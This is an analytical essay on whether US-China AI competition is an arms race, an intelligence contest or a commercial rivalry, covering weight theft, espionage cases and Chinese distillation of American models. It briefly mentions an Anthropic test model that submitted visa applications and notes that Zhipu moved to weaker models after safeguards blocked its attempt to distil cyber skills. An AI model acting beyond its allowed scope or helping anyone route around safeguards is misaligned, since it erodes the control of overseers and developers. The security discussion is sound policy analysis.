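Lindsay replied that scale makes intelligence more important without changing its purpose. He added that Cyber Command had institutional reasons to describe its work as military, much as the US Air Force once promoted strategic bombing partly to win its independence. Those reasons may explain why the command prefers its theory, but they do not make it wrong. Rovner's essay raises a more practical difficulty. No formula can show when accumulated losses become intolerable to a rival, and it is hard to separate the effect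 of cyber operations from everything else that governments do to each other. The effect of North Korea's thefts is unusually clear because money is easy to count.

Both arguments apply to parts of the competition over frontier AI. Only a few companies have model weights worth a major operation to steal, and if they guard them properly, Lindsay's limit on deception applies. Distillation and the theft of research ideas are closer to what Fischerkeller and Harknett describe, since a developer can open many accounts and an intelligence service can collect from many employees. If enough of these small gains let a country catch up, the intelligence contest would also decide the balance of capability, which an arms race is supposed to decide. That would weaken the view that intelligence is a minor support to other kinds of competition, but not the view that states compete mainly by secret means.

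Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, proposed keeping the model but separating espionage, which gathers information, from covert action, which tries to cause some effect. Spies hide to keep their access. Sponsors of covert action often hide for political reasons, such as limiting escalation or avoiding blame at home, and their rivals may know who is responsible. Covert action can therefore send a message, and its results are easier to measure than those of espionage. For AI, this distinction keeps part of MAIM viable, since a government can publicly deny sabotage while making sure that its rival understands the message.

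Chesney and Smeets later edited a book on the question, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023). In *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, a RUSI commentary on the book, Louise Marie Hurel asks how many countries can take part in such a contest. About 45 had set up military cyber organisations by 2021, but she doubts that many could achieve much through cumulative operations, and some governments are more interested in watching their own citizens. Her objection matters less for frontier AI, where two countries dominate. In the roundtable, Nina Kollars of the Naval War College argued that companies, hackers and activists collect and exploit so much data that states are not the main players. That criticism applies more easily to AI.

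### The intelligence director's task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal AI task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, so the choice could suggest that Washington now sees AI mainly as a contest between spies.

The details make that doubtful. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton himself has a background in financial regulation as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Combs's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026). His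 Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was only in July.

The task force's early work is mostly about overseeing American companies. It adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control and accountability of models. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A few days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

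Its leaders also talk as if they are in a race. In an interview excerpted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton said the president wanted the group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence". In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, told Curi (2026) that "we need to win", though he also expected Clayton to watch the intelligence agencies closely.

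*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The system resembles counter-intelligence in that it could help officials notice foreign theft sooner, but the task force also wants to hear about models that misbehave with no foreign help. The June memorandum is better evidence for the intelligence-contest model, because it directs the agencies to spy on foreign AI and protect America's own.

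### What would count against the model

When one country makes a leap in capability, the intelligence-contest model predicts that the country behind will spy more and the one ahead will tighten its security, whereas the arms-race model predicts that the country behind will raise its state spending to match. Suppose an American company released a model far better than any Chinese one. If the intelligence-contest model is right, Chinese attempts to break into that company, recruit its staff or distil its model should increase within a year, and by more than attempts against less advanced American developers. The comparison is necessary because a general rise in reports might only mean that companies had become better at detecting spies. The prediction would be wrong if the attempts did not increase and Beijing instead spent heavily on compute.

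The two models also differ on what causes the worst crises. In the arms-race model, the cause is the prospect of a lead that the other side can never close. In the intelligence-contest model, it is an operation, such as the murder of a researcher, that breaks a tacit limit, regardless of who is ahead.

The test depends on whether a data centre falls under Rovner's exception for critical infrastructure, which rests largely on harm to civilians. By that standard, covert sabotage that ruins a training run but hurts nobody and leaves public services working should not provoke a violent response. The victim might bring indictments, impose sanctions, expel diplomats or retaliate with sabotage of its own. Any of these would fit the tolerance that studies of cyber escalation have generally found. A military strike in response, or a serious threat of one, would count against the model. So would a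 military crisis over a rival's growing lead when neither side had broken any limit.

Finally, the intelligence-contest model predicts that the two countries will accept some limits in the competition over AI without a treaty, even while they are evenly matched and both still stealing. American and Soviet intelligence officers came to accept similar limits without needing a treaty: they tolerated aggressive methods against each other but not against family members. The arms-race model predicts that neither country will hold back without a limit it can verify.

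The absence of a treaty does not help decide between the two models, since an unrestrained arms race would have no treaty either. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees little sign of a US-Chinese agreement on AI arms control, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for artificial general intelligence. The two countries' choice of targets would be better evidence. If the intelligence contest model is right, both countries' intelligence services should keep going after weights and training methods over the next five years or so, while leaving researchers' families alone and avoiding malware that spreads beyond its target. If their attacks become less discriminating as the gap between the two countries narrows, the intelligence contest model is wrong about restraint.

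## The case that neither model fits

In both models, governments are the main competitors and they compete mainly for security. Many critics argue instead that the competition is mostly commercial, and often add that talk of a race helps to create one.

### Competing to spread AI

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are on different paths and could each lead in different fields. American companies build the best models and control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies control about ten percent. Chinese companies are gaining ground by spreading slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and by putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which neither country clearly wins.

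Security can still be important even if neither model fits. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition into five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. Kahl objects that the White House imagines a single race with a finish line. He told Christopher Chivvis in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that both American parties want to compete with China but have not agreed on what end state they want.

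In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) ask what winning the race would mean. They argue that military leads have always been temporary, so the United States could win a lasting victory only by using its lead to conquer China, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think that officials who want that should say so, and that otherwise an American lead in AI is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other industry and does not justify giving up ordinary regulation.

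Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader's progress can help the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those industries depend on factories and hands-on skill as well as ideas. An American lead in chips could therefore outlast several leads in models.

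The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power mainly through adoption, as they spread slowly through whole economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from that period's inventions because it had many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work in one industry after another. Ding therefore advises governments to train many competent users and worry less about who invents things first.

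Suppose one country's AI makes the firms that adopt it 20 percent more productive, but those firms make up only 10 percent of the economy. The economy as a whole becomes 2 percent more productive. If a rival's weaker AI makes firms only 15 percent more productive but reaches 40 percent of its economy, the rival gains 6 percent.

Researchers disagree about which country is better at spreading AI through its economy. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much stronger at producing innovations than at spreading them. Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen take a more favourable view in a paper on China's "diffusion-forward" strategy. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the paper, China's priority has been to use AI across many sectors of the physical economy. Chen adds in a Harvard Kennedy School piece that this requires local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, a large home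 market and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor. Those are good reasons to expect wide adoption, but they do not show how much has taken place.

In the Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman also thinks spreading AI matters more than reaching the frontier first, but he makes an exception for a few narrow uses in national security. If a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, a spy service needs only one copy and some people who can use it, even if the rest of the country's economy never adopts it.

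Militaries are slower to adopt new models for most uses. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. With delays this long, a three-month lead in developing models has little value for these uses.

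The diffusion argument is weakest if AI starts speeding up its own development. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and rivals would start the same process soon after. But Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The follower might still catch up, but its government would have good reason to be afraid in the meantime.

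### Companies as the main competitors

The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Ferguson sees two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further in an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, arguing that the real race to artificial general intelligence is between companies, most of them American.

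Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, describes something similar in China. Z.AI gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own machines, and MiniMax gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. Companies release open-weight models for their own reasons. Alibaba does it to sell cloud services, and DeepSeek does it to attract researchers. Graylin thinks neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025.

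The arms-race model fits this case poorly. Richardson's equations assume that someone in each country raises or lowers its level of arms in response to the other country, but no official sets the level of American AI spending.

The intelligence-contest model has a different problem, because AI companies copy both domestic and foreign rivals. OpenAI overtook Google with an architecture that Google had published. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and the American company Cursor based a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Graylin says most or all laboratories distil one another's models, including those of domestic rivals. If American companies routinely copy each other by the same methods, a Chinese company's copying is not by itself evidence of a contest between states.

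Companies in both countries still answer to their governments. Graylin acknowledges that Beijing can direct Chinese developers when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some of the leading ones to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

### How race talk could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave distinguished three dangers: race rhetoric, which can do harm even if nobody is racing; an actual race; and someone winning it. Talk of a race makes other countries look like enemies and careful debate look like delay. In Richardson's terms, it raises k and l, the strength of each country's reaction, without any change in what the other has built. If governments believe the talk and start to race, developers have reason to neglect safety, and the risk of conflict rises.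 A winner might then hold dangerously concentrated power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

Later evidence suggests that companies did a lot to promote this talk in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than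 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules.

According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses at hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 often appealed to rivalry between countries and linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and a number of senators took up that link.

The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument. It also shows companies using the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports so that China would not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia wanted looser ones so that the world would run on American technology. Talking about a race evidently helps a company get the government's attention, but it does not determine which policy the government should adopt.

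Its clearest effect may be on regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. The belief makes sense only if a lead will last, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if racing without rules makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three premises. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

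Politicians act on the belief anyway. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban never became law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not fully do what people intend.

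The best test case came on 21 May 2026, when President Trump put off signing an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had lobbied him by telephone to drop the order. Sacks reportedly also feared that voluntary testing would turn into compulsory licensing, an objection that does not depend on competition with China. The retreat was only partial. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework with access up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article.

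In Edelman's view, the race often serves to justify policies in the United States after the fact. A clear example is President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Sacks then cited the Chinese model as proof that Trump had been right.

But Edelman also thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", which is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race as largely a Western fiction. Chinese documents support both views. China's main plan for using AI across its economy does not mention artificial general intelligence, and Transformer found no concerted government effort to bring the country's compute under central control. But Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri sees a weaker form of the Regulation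 Sacrifice in Beijing, where officials in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Since outsiders cannot observe how Chinese officials reach such decisions, his evidence for their motives is circumstantial.

### What an intelligence label might do

The American government has not adopted the language of an intelligence contest, so its effects can only be inferred. It would probably weaken regulation less than the language of an arms race. A contest with no end point gives officials less reason to rush, and preventing theft requires rules about who may enter a laboratory, who may copy its files and how its owners must protect them.

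Research would become less open. An article in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, warns that the secrecy of a military programme would prevent the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems. Counter-intelligence supervision of laboratories would have the same effect. American and Chinese scientists still do a significant amount of AI research together despite the limited cooperation between their governments, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). An officer looking for spies would see those contacts as a way for secrets to leak. Safety research is hard to exempt, because a paper on how to stop a model from deceiving its users may also reveal how its developer trained it. Some secrecy might help, since teams in the model of Armstrong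 and colleagues usually take more care when they know less about their rivals, but that model doesn't include the sharing of safety methods.

Vetting would burden foreign-born researchers most, and China has already told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Secrecy can also lead to more secrecy. If American laboratories stopped publishing, Chinese developers would have more reason to steal the research they can now read.

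Companies would also have reasons to promote this label. A developer losing customers to a cheap imitator could call ordinary distillation espionage and ask the government to shut the imitator out. American officials might then protect the company's profits, believing that national security was at stake.

### Why governments may still compete over security

Neither line of criticism refutes the two models. Governments can treat a commercial product as a security matter whenever they choose, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Similarly, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy them. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. Chinese laboratories short of compute would presumably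 have bought some if they had been free to.

A fear can also shape policy regardless of who spread it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The officials were much blunter in private than in public, which suggests that they believed what they were saying, although officials also brief reporters for effect. If both governments believe in a race and spend accordingly, the arms-race model will predict their behaviour reasonably well, even if the belief began as a sales pitch. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore better as an explanation of how an arms race could start than as a reason to think one is impossible.

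A fear that rests on exaggeration calls for a different remedy, because it might shrink if officials had better information about what China is doing. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American action plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. One anecdote can't establish how Chinese policy responds to American language, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted this kind of effect.

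### Telling a commercial contest from a security contest

The most useful evidence comes from decisions in which profit and security conflict. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts military and economic aims. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would keep its best systems even from friendly countries, in case they leaked. A government seeking economic supremacy would act more like a country securing oil than one building nuclear weapons, and would presumably want as many foreign customers as possible.

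By this standard, American policy on chips has become more commercial. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how a consensus in Washington that security came before selling key technology to rivals broke down, and how exporting American chips and models around the world became a new priority. Policy on the most capable models looks more focused on security. In spring 2026, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, at a cost to an American business. But Kahn notes that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, so hostility to Anthropic may explain part of the decision.

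China's reluctance to buy H200s is also ambiguous, because it could reflect fear of depending on an enemy or a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. Protection would be a poor explanation if Beijing also kept out American products that no Chinese company could replace, and fear of dependence would be a poor explanation if Beijing let such products in as soon as its own industry had nothing to lose.

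Trade negotiations offer another test. A government that gives up its controls on chips or models in return for lower tariffs or larger farm exports is treating those controls as commercial assets, while one that refuses every such offer probably thinks its safety depends on the controls. If either government paid for a very large training run with no prospect of customers, that would also be strong evidence of a security contest.

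The effect of company lobbying is harder to isolate, but the timing of policy changes could help. If officials are responding to China, American controls and spending should change soon after Chinese advances, whether or not companies lobby. If officials are responding mainly to companies, the changes should follow lobbying campaigns and elections, and officials should react little to a Chinese advance that threatens no American company's business.

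## How far theft narrows the gap between rivals

A state that can copy a frontier model for much less than it costs to build one has little reason to match its rival's spending. The intelligence-contest model explains more of the competition than the arms-race model if copying brings the state most of the way to the frontier, and less if the state still has to build most things itself. How far copying narrows the gap differs for weights, know-how and distillation, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

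### Stealing the weights

Weights are the most valuable thing to steal because they hold the result of all the work that went into the model. RAND (2024) cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The developer could no longer monitor how the model was used or cut off access to it.

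A frontier model takes up terabytes, which gives it some protection against theft. Sending one terabyte out of a data centre at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it takes about three months, which gives the owner much more time to notice. Such limits don't protect the model's architecture, because an engineer can memorize it.

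After interviewing 32 experts from government, security companies and AI laboratories, RAND defined five security levels. Each level reflects the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Security level | Attackers a developer can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
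| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the attackers at level 5 have expertise years ahead of anything public. No company can buy protection against them off the shelf. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He wants the United States to have the option of level 5 security in case it becomes strategically important.

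On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached it. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques.

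If these accounts are right, a capable state that made the theft a priority would have a good chance of succeeding. But by early December, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen frontier weights. The known losses are leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, which RAND counts as one certain case and one arguable one. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state.

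The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The victim might not notice or might prefer to keep quiet, and a spy service could secretly run a stolen model for years. The behavior of Chinese companies is slightly better evidence. In 2026 several of them went to great trouble to send Claude millions of questions through fake accounts, which would make little sense if they had Claude's weights. But they would have had the same reason to do this if a spy service had stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

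### Taking know-how

The best-documented theft from a leading American AI company did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to American prosecutors, he began in 2022 to copy confidential material into the notes application on his work laptop, convert the notes to PDFs and upload them to a personal account. He uploaded hundreds of files in about a year. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he founded his own company in China. While he was abroad, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work.

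The files described the chips and software that Google uses to link thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. They pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China catch up in computing infrastructure.

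The case supports the intelligence-contest model only in part. Ding seems to have acted mainly as an entrepreneur who expected his government to approve, and no public evidence shows that a spy service directed him. No one has shown that the files he took sped up a Chinese project.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal it. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, so that few people ever know a complete idea. Against the most capable states, a laboratory might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. These measures would interfere with ordinary research, and some could take years to prepare.

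Know-how is also less useful to a thief who is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving its own. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves. Ideas also spread without theft. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on.

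### The case against the Chinese companies

Distillation is the only kind of copying that American officials describe as both routine and enormous. Their main public account is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, issued in September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that defends American civilian networks. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

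Because American developers don't sell to customers in China, the companies allegedly go through "transfer stations", resellers that hide the customer's identity. The agencies advise American developers to share what they know about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Giving thieves subtly altered information is an old counter-intelligence method, and it fits the intelligence-contest model well.

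The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3, released in December 2024, and the original R1, released in January 2025. But at least eight of the twelve came out later: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The last three also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say the campaign ended.

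DeepSeek kept updating both models and released V3.1 and V3.2 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant the whole family. That would explain why later American models are on the list, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled three of them before they existed. Most of the list has no bearing on the version of R1 that startled Washington in January 2025. At the time, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, yet o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that came before R1, is not on the list.

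The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible but doubtful. Fable 5 was still new when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), and the Commerce Department's order had kept it offline from 12 June until 1 July. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that on this timeline Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on Kimi K3. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

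Despite these errors, the agencies may still be right about the campaigns, for which there is more detailed evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the daily averages are the better comparison.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
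|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train the company's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. Both companies also collected Claude's reasoning for training.

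Those customers included a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. A Russian contractor's requests exposed live passwords for a government database. The Chinese companies had therefore sent an American company secrets from their own country's military and from a friendly country. It is hard to believe that a Chinese spy service would have designed such an operation. The agencies claim only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government directed them.

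Anthropic's numbers warrant caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, outsiders have not seen its logs, and some of the exchanges were relayed customer requests that may never have become training data. It also shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may not be fully independent of the company. OpenAI has separately accused Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of who was responsible.

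In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington has made distillation a priority issue to coordinate Congress, the executive branch and American companies. That may be so, but it does not show whether the accused companies carried out the distillation.

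### What distillation contributes

A company can send Claude millions of questions and still gain little from training its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, mostly helps at the start of post-training, when a developer trains its model to imitate good written answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model tries problems itself and the developer rewards successful attempts. Copied answers can't replace those attempts, because the model has to learn from its own, and generating them takes a lot of compute.

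Some people who train models see distillation as a starting point rather than the main source of a model's ability. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra and describes distilling models there, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the major gains in capability come from reinforcement learning. He suspects that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts to write examples. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows, and says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set some Chinese companies back only temporarily, and would hurt independent start-ups more than the big technology companies.

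One of the earlier doubts is now out of date. When Anthropic first accused DeepSeek in February 2026, it reported about 150,000 exchanges, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, reasonably called the effect negligible. The same article treated the roughly 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax as substantial, and estimated them at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would come to roughly 120 to 300 billion tokens, though DeepSeek may not have used all of them for training.

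Epoch AI made the most useful attempt to measure the benefit, by examining what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest of these models scored 94.3 percent on competition mathematics, against R1's 97.3, and 62.1 percent on difficult science questions, against R1's 71.5. The smallest scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 in science. Distillation can evidently transfer a narrow skill very cheaply, but it transfers broad ability less well.

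Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably by less than the roughly tenfold gap that many Chinese developers face. If it cut the need to a quarter, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times, which would help the follower a lot but still leave it short of chips.

The history of the gap does not show how much theft has narrowed it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by SCSP, a Washington policy group, charts American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, and the gap grew while some of them were under way. SCSP, which wants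 stronger action against distillation, concedes that "convergence does not establish causation".

Cyber skills, however, offer some evidence that copying matters. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards and moved on to models with weaker ones. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos, which it does not sell to the public. In the American and British government tests of July, Kimi K3 was far behind top American models in cyberattack ability, although it was close to them on general tests. Chinese models thus seem to lag most in a skill that American developers guard closely. One would expect this if copying mattered, but also if Chinese companies cared more about other skills.

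### A stolen model still needs chips

Suppose a developer finishes a new model that its rival would need nine months to match. The rival steals the weights at once and takes two months to get the model running, so the lead falls from nine months to two. But the developer has enough chips to run a million copies, while the rival has a tenth of the compute and can run 100,000.

Over the first nine months, the developer's copies do nine million copy-months of work. The rival's copies run for seven of those months and do 700,000, about 8 percent as much. Without the theft, the rival would have had none of this work. For a spy service that wants to break into a few hundred networks, 100,000 copies may be more than enough, and the theft provides nearly all the benefit of having the model. For a country that wants to speed up its research or staff its offices with AI, most of the disadvantage remains.

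The advantage also fades. If the developer has a better model six months later and has locked the rival out by then, the rival is again about nine months from matching the newest model, unless the stolen model has sped up the rival's own research. To stay two months behind, the rival has to steal every important model.

A tenfold gap is realistic for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that developers use as a unit of measurement. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In the example, 7 percent would mean 70,000 copies. These figures compare only two sites, but Colin Kahl's estimate that American companies control about seven times as much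 compute as Chinese ones is fairly close.

Smuggling is unlikely to close the gap soon. Advanced chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Huawei struggles to get. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can also rent computing capacity abroad, which is not included in Huawei's output.

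Soviet atomic espionage is the best historical comparison. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had saved Moscow at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. Without the spies, the Soviet Union might have tested its first bomb five or six years after the first American test instead of four.

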